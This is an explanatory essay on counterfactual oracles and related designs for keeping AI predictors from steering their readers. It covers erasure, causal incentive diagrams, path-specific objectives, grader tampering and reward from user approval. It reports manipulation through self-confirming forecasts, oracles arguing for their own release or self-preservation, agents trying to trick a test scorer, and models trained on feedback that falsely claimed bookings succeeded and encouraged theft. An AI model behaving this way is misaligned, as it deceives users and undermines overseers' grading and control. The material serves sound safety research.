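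Heitzig's objection is strongest when people want to know what will happen to them. But a warning should often give the value that would occur if nobody read it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. In the intensive care example, an oracle rewarded for ordinary accuracy understated the risk of death, and patients went without extra care. If doctors give no extra care when they receive no forecast, a counterfactual oracle reports the 90% risk without that care. The doctors then provide it, and the risk falls to 20%. The patients benefit greatly, and although the forecast turns out badly wrong, the error doesn't reduce the oracle's reward.

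### The six premises

The derivation shows that a particular kind of system, in a particular situation, has no incentive to steer its readers. It rests on six premises:

- **P1.** All reward comes from erased episodes.
- **P2.** An erased answer affects nothing that fixes the true value.
- **P3.** The grade depends only on the answer and the true value.
- **P4.** The oracle cares only about the present episode.
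- **P5.** The oracle weighs only the causal effects of its own answer.
- **P6.** Training produces a system with this objective.

P1 to P3 describe the arrangements around the oracle. P4 and P5 describe how it reasons about its reward, and P6 connects this idealised reasoner to whatever system developers build.

Developers might be tempted to relax P1, because grading the answers people read would provide far more training data. In the 0.7 example, suppose they erase half the answers but grade all of them the same way. The best report rises from 0.7 to 0.8, a compromise between accuracy in erased episodes and steering in the others. If they erase a quarter of the answers or fewer, the best report is 1, the same as with no erasures. Rare erasures therefore give very little protection unless the answers people read receive no reward.

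P2 fails if an erased answer leaks. Suppose one erased answer in five reaches the public. The oracle can then expect its report to have a fifth of its usual influence on the event, and its best report is 0.725. The distortion is small because most erased answers don't leak, but an oracle that could write a long message might find ways to give a leaked answer more influence.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, people who still want an answer may put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle can anticipate this, and will then predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, rather than what happens when they read neither, as intended. In the company experiment, if the second oracle published a forecast of 6, the first would learn to forecast 7.8. If each oracle served as the other's backup and both kept learning, their forecasts would climb towards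 10.5, the self-confirming value that the design was supposed to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only as long as their validation system, which automatically grades the answers no person reads, is not vulnerable to manipulation. If some answer could exploit a software fault to get full marks, a reward-maximising oracle would give that answer whatever the true value of F. Since the oracle doesn't know which answers will be erased, people would read the same exploit in the episodes where the answer isn't erased. A grader that subtracts one number from another offers little to exploit, but the risk grows with richer answers. In the comments on Armstrong's contest post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed grading answers in ordinary language by having an automated system,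 such as a language model, compare them with a human's answer.

P4 rules out answers chosen for their effect on later episodes. A reader quoted in a discussion of the *oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message, K. Most answers are not erased, so sooner or later somebody reads K, releases the system and gives it the maximum reward. The reply was that the reward is episodic. By the time anyone reads K, the episode in which the oracle wrote it has ended, and an oracle that cares only about that episode gains nothing from what happens next. Without P4, always answering K makes sense, and so does a more modest strategy. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, points out in the contest comments that an oracle that cares about more than the current episode could use its answer to one question to make the next question easier.

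Ending an episode on time does not by itself make a system indifferent to later episodes. In the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant worries that an intelligent oracle might find a way to preserve itself before the shutdown. Another replies that the design needs a way to make the oracle care only about the current question, and that finding one may be hard.

An oracle could satisfy P4 and still steer if it followed functional decision theory and treated its own choice and the choices of similar systems as one. The *oracle paper* also discusses this possibility. An oracle might reason that if it answers K, similar oracles in the past probably answered K as well. Some of their answers were not erased, and people who read them may have changed the world in ways that help the present oracle. Its own answer causes none of this, so an oracle that satisfies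 P5 ignores the connection. Without P5, each oracle could have a reason to manipulate readers for the benefit of the others. Hubinger raised the same concern about separate runs of one system, which might cooperate without communicating to make people easier to predict.

P6 is different in kind because the derivation does not cover training. It shows that a system trying to maximise this reward would not steer, but developers want to conclude that a system trained with this reward will not steer. Christiano objects to that inference in the contest comments. He wants arguments that training will produce a model with the desired property, and he regards arguments from incentives as more speculative. Training could produce a system that scores well in erased episodes but pursues some other goal, and that system might manipulate its readers even though manipulation earns no reward.

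The premises also fail in different ways. If P1 or P3 fails, the reward can favour a harmful answer. If P2 fails because of a second oracle, the first oracle may stay honest, but the question it answers changes. If P6 fails, the system may steer even when the reward is exactly as intended, so inspecting the erasure device and the grader would reveal no fault.

### Conditioning on erasure instead of rewarding it

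Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward, or whether a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence would do. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answers that such a predictor would do. It receives a history of past observations and predictions, and must predict the next observation. Sometimes an erasure hides its prediction, and the history then includes a special marker, e. To answer a question, the predictor gives its best prediction of the next observation assuming that e comes next, whether or not an erasure follows.

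If no information leaks, the probability of the next observation, given the history and an erasure, does not depend on the prediction. This is the counterpart of 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) in the original design. This independence also makes the output easy to interpret as a prediction of what people would have observed had they not seen it. A self-confirming prediction can't be interpreted as simply, and it is difficult to say in advance what one might be without understanding how people will respond.

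Armstrong also suggests using the predictor to estimate how manipulative a prediction could be, by comparing its output with and without the assumption that the prediction is erased. For the company with a base profit of 6, the outputs would be 6 and 10.5, and the difference would show how strongly the forecast can raise the profit. But the comparison can miss influence. In the 0.7 example, the only self-confirming forecast equals the unread probability, so the difference is zero, even though publishing a forecast of 1 would move the event's probability to 0.85. And where several forecasts are self-confirming, as in the bank-run example, the result depends on which one the predictor returns.

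The same post extends the idea to systems that can act in other ways. Designers specify a default action and a route through which the system should not gain, such as people reading its predictions. The system then evaluates each possible action as if that route behaved as it would have under the default. An oracle is the special case in which the route is people reading its answer and the default is a hidden answer.

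*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses the related approach of asking a predictive model to simulate a world where nobody sees its predictions. It describes this as significant progress towards a predictor that doesn't take its own influence into account, but warns that concern for later episodes, acausal reasoning or a badly implemented counterfactual could bring back the incentive to steer. It also recommends simulating a world without other predictive AI models, or one where people ignore them, which is a stricter version of Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule about a second oracle.

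### Erasure in an imagined world

Holtman's design moves the erasures out of the real world. The system operates and collects observations in a *learning world*, then uses those observations to build a model, the *planning world*, in which it chooses its actions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* had already drawn the original oracle as two linked worlds, one actual and one counterfactual, in a causal diagram published in 2019, but Holtman makes the second world a component of the system itself.

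People see every answer on a screen in the learning world, but the screen is always blank in the planning world. To answer a question about the near future, the system projects what would happen if the screen were blank and chooses the answer that best matches that projection. For the company with a base profit of 6, it projects what would happen if investors received no forecast and predicts a profit of 6. Real investors then see that number and push the profit to 7.8.

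Because the only score that guides the choice of an answer comes from the planning world, this design never has to withhold an answer, and P1 holds by construction. Discussing a similar design for a stop button, Holtman argues that it is a mistake to treat the system in the planning world and the system in the real world as one agent with one reward function. The second-oracle problem remains. If the imagined people respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle, the projection includes the effects of that oracle's answer.

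Holtman's design also depends more heavily on learning. The system must predict how people behave after a blank screen, but its record contains no blank screens. The random erasures in the original design supply this experience, and Holtman interprets them as a form of exploration, in which a system occasionally takes an unusual action to find out what happens. As a substitute, he suggests using past occasions when people asked about something unrelated and the answer told them nothing about the present question. For example, a system predicting how a bank's customers behave without a forecast of a run could study days when they asked only about the weather. But if people always ask about runs when a bank looks weak, those days will mostly come from periods when the bank was safe, and the system will have to guess how customers behave in the cases that matter most.

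## What the absence of an incentive leaves possible

If the argument's six premises hold, the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to steer its readers. But most of its answers still reach people and change what they do. The protection this design gives therefore depends on what "no incentive" rules out, which researchers have made precise with causal diagrams.

### The path from answer to reward

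A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem, with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. One node represents the decision, one or more represent the reward, and the rest represent the other relevant variables. Arrows into the decision show what the system knows when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, a system has such an incentive over a variable X if its decision can change its reward by changing X. To test for one, take the system's best decision and keep all its other effects, but give X the value it would have had under a different decision, d. Call that value X_d. If U is the total reward and U[X_d] is the total reward after this substitution, the incentive exists when

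𝔼(U[X_d]) ≠ 𝔼(U)

for some d, under every optimal way of deciding.

In the earlier 0.7 example, an ordinary oracle reports 1 and has an expected squared error of 0.15. If the report stayed at 1 but the event responded as if it had been 0.7, the expected error would rise to 0.30, so the ordinary oracle has an instrumental control incentive over the event. For a counterfactual oracle, having the event respond to a different report would not change its expected error, because nobody reads an erased report.

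Everitt and colleagues prove that if no chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward, there is no instrumental control incentive over X, whatever the numbers are. If there is such a chain, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers.

In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, an arrow runs from the question to the answer, and another from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. All three have arrows to the reward. The answer therefore affects the reward both directly, when the grader compares it with the truth, and indirectly, through the state of the world, which is how a self-confirming forecast works.

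*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws the counterfactual oracle in two linked worlds, which form a *twin network*. An arrow runs from the answer to the actual world, but none runs from the actual world to the reward. The reward depends on the question, the answer and the counterfactual world, which the answer cannot affect. The oracle still gains from accuracy because the direct arrow from answer to reward remains, but it no longer gains from the answer's effect on its readers.

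A single diagram of the random procedure would appear to show a complete chain from answer to world to reward, even though the two links never operate in the same episode. The answer affects the world only when people read it, and the world affects the reward only when they don't. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) therefore drew one diagram for read mode and another for reward mode in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They wrote that the oracle has an incentive in reward mode, meaning that control over the world would raise the reward if the system had it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that a chess program would then have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no way to do so. Under their narrower definition, which the 2021 paper refined, the counterfactual oracle has no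 such incentive in either mode.

The causal diagram still has an arrow from the answer to the actual world, so the answer can affect the world even when the oracle has no incentive to control it. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude side effects from their definition of an instrumental control incentive, so every optimal policy might push a variable X in the same direction without there being any such incentive over X.

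### Indifference and care

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) proves that an agent with a constant reward in some event acts as if that event were impossible, provided it cannot affect the event's probability. Suppose a gambler gets the same reward if a coin lands heads, whatever she does. She will bet on tails at any odds, as if she were certain of tails. Similarly, a counterfactual oracle always receives a reward of zero when people read its answer, so it acts as if no one will ever read it.

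The paper's main example is a robot at a concert venue that gives adults wristbands at the door and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Under a badly chosen reward, it gives everyone wristbands to sell more drinks. People check the identity cards of 1% of the guests at random. If the robot's reward varies only when they make a check, it acts as if they check everyone, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

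That reward doesn't depend on the teenagers' welfare, but it is enough to protect them because checking a guest's card doesn't change her age or the right decision. Reading an oracle's forecast, however, can change the event it predicts. In the company experiment, a profit forecast of 6 was correct if nobody read it, but the profit was 7.8 when people did.

That error was harmless, but others might not be. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of survival if nobody publishes a forecast. Its lenders withdraw their loans whenever a published forecast is below 80%, and without the loans it always fails. The counterfactual oracle reports 70%, the lenders withdraw, and the company fails. The oracle did not choose 70% in order to ruin the company, but it would have given the same answer if it had foreseen the ruin, because any other number would have scored worse after an erasure and the company's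 failure would not have affected the score. A careful adviser would have warned people not to publish the forecast. The indifference paper expresses the hope that later research will produce agents that actively assist the people guiding them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, identify when removing an incentive is enough. They call part of the world *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily cause harm there, and *stable* if action not aimed at harm is unlikely to cause it. They compare something with both properties to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Removing the incentive protects readers who are manipulable but stable. It does not protect the company above, which is not stable because an honestly reported number destroys it.

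A single example can show that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. That reasoning would apply less well if everyone consulted the same oracle and trusted it more than any other source.

### When influence goes together with reward

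Similar questions arise for systems that recommend posts. A recommender that maximises clicks can get more of them by changing its users' opinions. Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts users would have made with their original opinions. The posts then cannot affect the reward by changing users' opinions.

Holtman gives an example in the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A recommender chooses five posts to suggest one after another, and the user leaves as soon as she declines one. She clicks on each cat post with probability 50%. She clicks on the first panda post with probability 40%, but if she does, she likes pandas so much that she clicks on every later one. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2. A recommender that maximises actual clicks therefore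 shows pandas and changes her opinion of them. If it instead calculates clicks as though her opinion stayed the same, the average for pandas is only 0.66, so it shows cats.

The remedy works here because the recommender can show her a post that doesn't change her opinions. Holtman points out that if every available post changed people's opinions, the recommender would change them no matter how it calculated its reward.

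Armstrong and Gorman use a mobile game that sells swords to illustrate a subtler problem. The game can match a newcomer with a stronger opponent who carries either an ordinary longsword or an expensive, flashy sword that is no better. If she loses to the flashy sword, she overrates it and buys it. The proposed remedy is to predict her purchases as if her ranking of the swords had not changed. But she also learns about the game from the match, and that affects her purchases too. If her knowledge and her ranking tend to change together, a system that selects matches for their effect on her knowledge will also select for their effect on her ranking. Armstrong and Gorman warn that the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating her ranking.

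One of the researchers who developed the definition agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced, especially when it is statistically related to the reward. The researcher said the team had added "instrumental" to the term to distinguish a system's subgoals from its side effects.

The counterfactual oracle is less exposed to this problem than the recommender. A recommender's clicks come from people who have seen its posts, so its designers can block some effects on users but must reward others. The counterfactual oracle's reward never depends on anyone reading its answer, so training cannot favour an answer for changing readers' knowledge, mood or trust. The remaining danger is that accurate answers happen to have harmful effects, as with the company and its lenders.

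### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues generalise these remedies. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it can be manipulated and a good reward for it is hard to specify. A user's preferences are delicate, for example, since few designers would want to write down which preferences people ought to have. A *path-specific objective* scores an action by its effects on the reward, excluding those that pass through the delicate part. As in Armstrong's extension of the sequence predictor, the system evaluates each action as if a default action had determined the state of that part.

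In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its options as if she stayed on the short path, so it gains nothing by pushing her and takes the long path. But if she falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

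Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It also shows the limits of indifference, because the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water. If pushing her took the agent no time or effort, the objective would give it no reason to avoid that either.

They also tested the idea in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but let the recommenders gain from users' loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service.

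Three versions of the path-specific objective made users' preferences drift less than ordinary training did, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed each user the same topics more often. In this simulation, influence was a by-product of accurate recommendation. The same could be true of an oracle, since people tend to rely more on a source that is usually right.

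The counterfactual oracle is a special case of the general method, and erasure gives it a practical advantage. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone cannot measure a path-specific effect, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Erasure physically blocks the path, and the grader then observes what happens. Designers also don't have to decide which of a reader's beliefs or preferences are delicate, because erasure blocks the effects on all of them.

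The general method has a different advantage in that it can leave useful paths open. The recommender can still be rewarded for serving its users, whereas the counterfactual oracle gets no reward for any answer that somebody reads.

### Many wordings with the same score

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only one number gets the best expected score, but an answer in ordinary language can state that number in many ways. "The chance is 70%" and "The chance is 70%, and anyone who waits will regret it" get the same score if only the number is graded, though they may affect a reader very differently.

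The reward gives the oracle no reason to choose the alarming version or to avoid it. When many answers have the same score, any other preference that training happened to leave in the system, however slight, could determine which one people read. It might be a preference for dramatic prose, or about what readers do next. Either would violate P6, the premise that training produces a system with exactly the intended objective.

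A stray preference can also distort the number itself, particularly when erasures are rare. Suppose the oracle slightly prefers people to read high forecasts. Moving a published forecast from 0 to 1 is worth 0.001 to it, on a scale where the largest possible squared error costs 1, and smaller moves are worth proportionally less. If it raises its report by d and the random device erases 1% of answers, its expected gain is

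0.99 × 0.001 × d − 0.01 × d²,

which is largest when d is about 0.05. An oracle that believed 0.70 would therefore report 0.75. If the device erased half the answers, the same preference would raise the report by only 0.0005. Making erasures rare lets people read more answers, but it also reduces the expected cost of a lie, while a preference about published answers keeps almost all its weight.

Designers can remove much of this freedom by accepting only a number, or by giving the lowest score to any answer with extra text. But they then lose the explanations that would help readers judge the forecast.

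### Harmful messages by chance

An oracle could also produce a message that persuades its readers to release it, even if no preference led it to choose that message. In an online exchange about the design, one critic worried that an untrained oracle would try many outputs almost at random and might stumble on such a message. The oracle would already have shut down by the time people read the message, but they could still act on it. The message might also contain the code for a successor.

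Another participant replied that the reward gives the oracle no incentive to write such messages, so the chance of it producing one by accident should be infinitesimal. The critic accepted this for an oracle that already maximises its reward perfectly, but not for one that is still learning. If erasures were about as rare as harmful messages, the oracle would learn so slowly that it might produce a harmful message before it had learned to answer well.

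The disagreement depends on how common dangerous answers are, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the oracle needs 1,000 erased episodes to learn its task, and 1% of episodes are erased. People will read about 99,000 answers while it learns. The chance that they read a dangerous one is about one in ten billion if one answer in 10¹⁵ is dangerous, but about one in ten if one in a million is.

The optimistic figure is reasonable for random strings of characters, since almost all of them are gibberish. It is harder to defend for a system that has already learned to write from human text, because its early answers would be fluent and some might be persuasive. Nobody in the exchange had an estimate of how often such a system would write something dangerous unprompted.

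Developers can reduce this risk, as participants in the exchange suggested, by training the oracle before anyone reads its answers and then using random erasures to keep its knowledge up to date. The participants also discussed whether giving zero reward for answers that people read might teach a learning system to treat good answers as bad. Skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer would avoid this problem.

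### The cost in usefulness

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer never arrived. That world is close to ordinary life if people rarely consult the oracle, but if they consult it every day, a missing answer is an unusual event. For example, residents of a valley who get a flood forecast every morning might take a missing forecast as a sign of danger and leave. The oracle would then correctly predict few casualties, because the missing forecast would have emptied the valley. Residents who read that prediction might be reassured and stay home.

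After an erasure, the grader still needs a result to check the answer against, which is easy to get for a share price but much harder to get for advice. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* uses the example of asking an oracle how best to solve climate change, with the aim of a healthy climate in 100 years. Even if people followed the plan, the reward would come far too late for training, and following a bad plan could do great harm. The counterfactual oracle has a further difficulty, because nobody can follow a plan that nobody has seen. If a machine carried out the hidden plan, there would be a result to grade, but the erased answer would then affect the world, contrary to P2.

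Committing to random tests after an erasure is practical when there are ten research teams to compare, as in the earlier example. It is much less practical when the oracle must invent the option, such as a new drug, because a random test is unlikely to include it.

### Limiting what an oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, addresses these drawbacks by letting people read every answer. The oracle still has an incentive to steer its readers, but it can only choose from a list, L, of answers that its designers think could not lead to its release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A longer list might include every message shorter than the shortest one that the designers believe could be dangerous. For example, a limit of five bits allows 32 answers.

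People read the answer, act on it and then reward the oracle according to what happens. If the question is which of ten companies' shares will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (10 − r)/9, where r is the rank of the company the oracle named, so naming the company that comes third earns 0.78. The reward can also depend on people's judgement. They might fund both the research project the oracle recommends and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice seems to them. A counterfactual oracle could not answer the question in this form, because nobody would know which project to fund after its answer was erased.

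Because people always read the answer, it can make itself come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*. The list must include a blank answer, ∅, which means that the oracle says nothing. A question is top answer preserving if

argmax 𝔼(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(R(o′)),

where argmax means the answer o′ on the list with the highest expected reward R. The left-hand side evaluates each answer as if the oracle had stayed silent, and the right-hand side evaluates it as if the oracle had actually given it. When they agree, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would.

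This condition allows a good deal of influence. Suppose the oracle earns 1 if the company it names does best and 0 otherwise. The table gives each company's probability of doing best if the oracle says nothing, and its probability if the oracle names it, for each of two ways investors might respond.

| Company | Oracle says nothing | Named, equal response | Named, strong response to C |
|---|---|---|---|
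| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If investors respond equally to any recommendation, naming a company raises its chances, but A remains the best answer. If C is a small company whose share price jumps when people start buying, the oracle does best by naming C, which would probably have lost otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst to ask, because the oracle largely determines the result instead of predicting it. To check the condition in advance, the people asking the question need some knowledge of how people will respond to each answer, and they may not have it.

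A short list of possible answers also does not guarantee that each one is harmless. A single word is unlikely to persuade anyone to release an AI system, but it can start a bank run. Designers who want longer answers cannot rely on combining short ones from different oracles, because messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

Designers could combine the two approaches by giving a counterfactual oracle a short list of permitted answers. The oracle would have no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on readers, and any stray preference could only influence which of those few answers it gave. But it would still be indifferent to its answer's effects. Suppose people ask it whether a company will survive, and the company has a 45% chance of surviving without a forecast. The oracle answers "no", and if the lenders then withdraw their loans, the company fails.

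## Assumptions about the reward and the grading

The argument for the counterfactual oracle treats the oracle's reward as a formula, but in practice a machine has to calculate it. Two of the six premises concern this step. P1 is that all reward comes from erased episodes, and P3 is that the grade depends only on the answer and the true value. P1 fails if designers also reward answers that people have read, as companies do when they train chatbots on their users' ratings. P3 fails if the oracle can interfere with the machine that calculates its reward.

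### Whether the oracle could influence its grader

In the formula, the reward in an erased episode is S(F, o), where F is the true value and o is the answer. The grading system that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe calculates S(f, o), where f is the value it has recorded for F. For a question about a share price, f is the number the data feed supplied. The two scores agree as long as the feed is correct, the stored answer stays unchanged and the computer calculates the score correctly. An oracle that could interfere with any of these could raise its reward without predicting anything.

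Wei Dai originally thought that simple precautions would prevent this. The oracle's answer stays in protected storage until grading. Meanwhile, people or other systems produce the correct answer, called the *label* in machine learning. They may look at the question but not at what the oracle wrote. A program then measures the distance between the oracle's answer and the label.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the post that the label and the grade both come from physical systems in the same world as the oracle, so the oracle's output could affect them. Nothing compares the answer directly with what the designers had in mind. He argued that making the grader very hard to hack has the same weakness as boxing, because the designers are still running a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you".

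Dai asked whether an oracle could give itself a perfect score when the program does so little. He conceded that it might, but thought the risk much smaller than in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, or in setups where people produce the labels after seeing the answer.

Turner's objection is about what the system is trying to do, while Dai's reply addresses how many opportunities it has to exploit the grader. Dai is right that a simple grader offers few, at least if the answer must be a single number. But the oracle runs on physical hardware before it answers, and the format of the answer doesn't limit what happens there. Interference during the computation might leave no trace in the answer, whereas readers might spot an exploit written into it.

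*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that spent days trying to trick the scorer of a security test. The evaluation organisation METR, which investigated the case with Greenblatt's group, concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked. An oracle that can only answer questions would have fewer ways to interfere with its grading, though not necessarily less reason to.

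### Three objectives that look the same in training

Paul Christiano replied to Dai that the usual training method, gradient descent, would not favour hacking the grader. In his view, the worry is really about whether training produces a system with the intended objective, which is the subject of P6. That led Dai to ask which objective the designers should intend. The discussion produced three candidates, each of which gives a different meaning to "making the error small":

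- **Recorded loss.** The oracle minimises the error that the grader writes down.
- **Actual distance.** The oracle minimises the real distance between its answer and the label, whatever the grader writes down.
- **Distance to a fixed label.** The oracle minimises that distance while treating the label as something it cannot influence.

An invented example shows how the objectives can favor different answers. Suppose an oracle believes that an event has probability 0.7, and the grader has two faults. If the oracle answers exactly 1, the grader records an error of zero. If the oracle answers exactly 0, the grader overwrites the label with 0, so that the answer matches. The table gives the expected squared error under each objective.

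| Answer | Recorded loss | Actual distance | Distance to a fixed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 (false grade) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 (altered label) | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Without the faults, all three objectives lead to an answer of 0.7. An oracle that minimises recorded loss can exploit the faults by answering either 1 or 0, which serve it equally well. An oracle that minimises actual distance gains nothing from a false grade, but it answers 0 to alter the label. Only the oracle that treats the label as fixed still answers 0.7 when the faults are present.

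Dai first thought that a system minimising actual distance would fully answer Turner's objection. He then partly retracted this, because such a system could also reduce the distance by changing the label. It might have to break out of its box to do so, which may be impossible, but Turner's description would still fit it. Dai concluded that designers need a system that minimises the distance while acting as if it had no causal influence on the label, even if it does. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce one.

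What counts as changing the label depends on how the system represents it. If the label is a number in a file, the oracle can change it by altering the file, but if the label is the event itself, the oracle has to change the event. In the second case, an oracle that had forecast a bank's failure would gain by making the bank fail, even in an erased episode. It would have no readers to influence, but it would have a reason to look for another way to cause the failure.

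The derivation works with any of the three objectives as long as P2 and P3 are true, since the objectives give different results only when something can alter the label or the grade. But the oracle's honesty then depends on equipment it can't tamper with, and Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would be safe however intelligent the oracle was. To meet that standard, the argument needs the objective that measures distance to a fixed label. An oracle with this objective compares every possible answer with the same label, so it gains nothing from a fault in the grader, even one it knows about. It only has to leave its own effect on the label out of the calculation, which doesn't require a false belief. Holtman's system does this by choosing an answer in an imagined world where the screen is blank.

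Good engineering can still keep an oracle with a worse objective, such as minimising recorded loss, honest for a time. Suppose the fault that produces a false grade works only with probability t. Answering 1 then has an expected recorded loss of 0.30(1 − t), which is lower than the 0.21 expected from answering 0.7 only if t is above 0.3. Below that level, the oracle answers 0.7. This protection works because the exploit requires a bad answer. An oracle that could interfere with the grader during its computation and still answer 0.7 would gain from even a tiny chance of success, unless a failed attempt increased its recorded loss.

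A long record of good answers cannot show which of the objectives a system has, because those objectives lead to the same answers until interference becomes possible. Whether training can select the right objective is a question about P6. A fixed label also doesn't remove the danger that somebody else, such as a future AI system whose actions the oracle can predict, will seize the grader.

### Rewarding readers' approval

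Designers have practical reasons to give up P1. Users' reactions are free to collect, are available for answers that people use, and cover questions that no machine can grade. But a reward based on those reactions depends on the reader.

If readers like optimistic forecasts and reward them with extra approval, this distorts the oracle's reports in the same way as the stray preference for high forecasts discussed earlier. Here, though, the designers have supplied the preference themselves, and it may be much stronger. Suppose moving a published forecast from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 to the reward instead of 0.001. An oracle that believes the probability is 0.7 then reports 0.75 when the designers erase half the answers, and 1 when they erase 1%. At the 1% rate, a bonus of just 0.007 would be enough to make it report 1.

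P4, which limits the oracle's concern to the present episode, is no help here, because the approval arrives within the episode.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn from this kind of reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and then collected new conversations. The study used about 128,000 opening prompts, covering 28 kinds of situation in four settings.

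| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish | Encourage it, for example gambling or theft |
| Help with a booking, using a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
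| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep the inventory straight so nobody would notice. Conversations in the study lasted only one or two turns, so the model learned to manipulate people without any reward for long-term planning.

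At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way. For the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward sound advice and left only a minority "gameable", meaning they could give harmful replies good ratings. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background notes about their character. It encouraged their harmful wishes and treated the other users appropriately. The model could also use notes that described no weakness. In another version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and it learned to tell them apart by that.

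The researchers also tried a version in which the opening messages gave no clue, so the model could identify gameable users only by talking with them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference, even when it supplied up to three quarters of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped falsely reporting that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the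 original.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that keeps failing. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does. The models are also old, although the largest one tested, with 27 billion parameters, became more harmful too. Because language models played the users, the experiment is in some ways better evidence about automatic graders than about people. The results should worry anyone who wants a language model to grade an oracle's answers in ordinary language, as Evan Hubinger suggested. His grader would at least have a human's answer for comparison, whereas the simulated users had only their own reactions.

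### The GPT-4o update and what readers notice

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that the company released to users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

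*The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway after good results in A/B tests, which compare users' responses to different versions. Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training, as a reward, and the decision to release it. The case fits the theory well, but the evidence is a company's explanation of its own mistake. Without a controlled comparison, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

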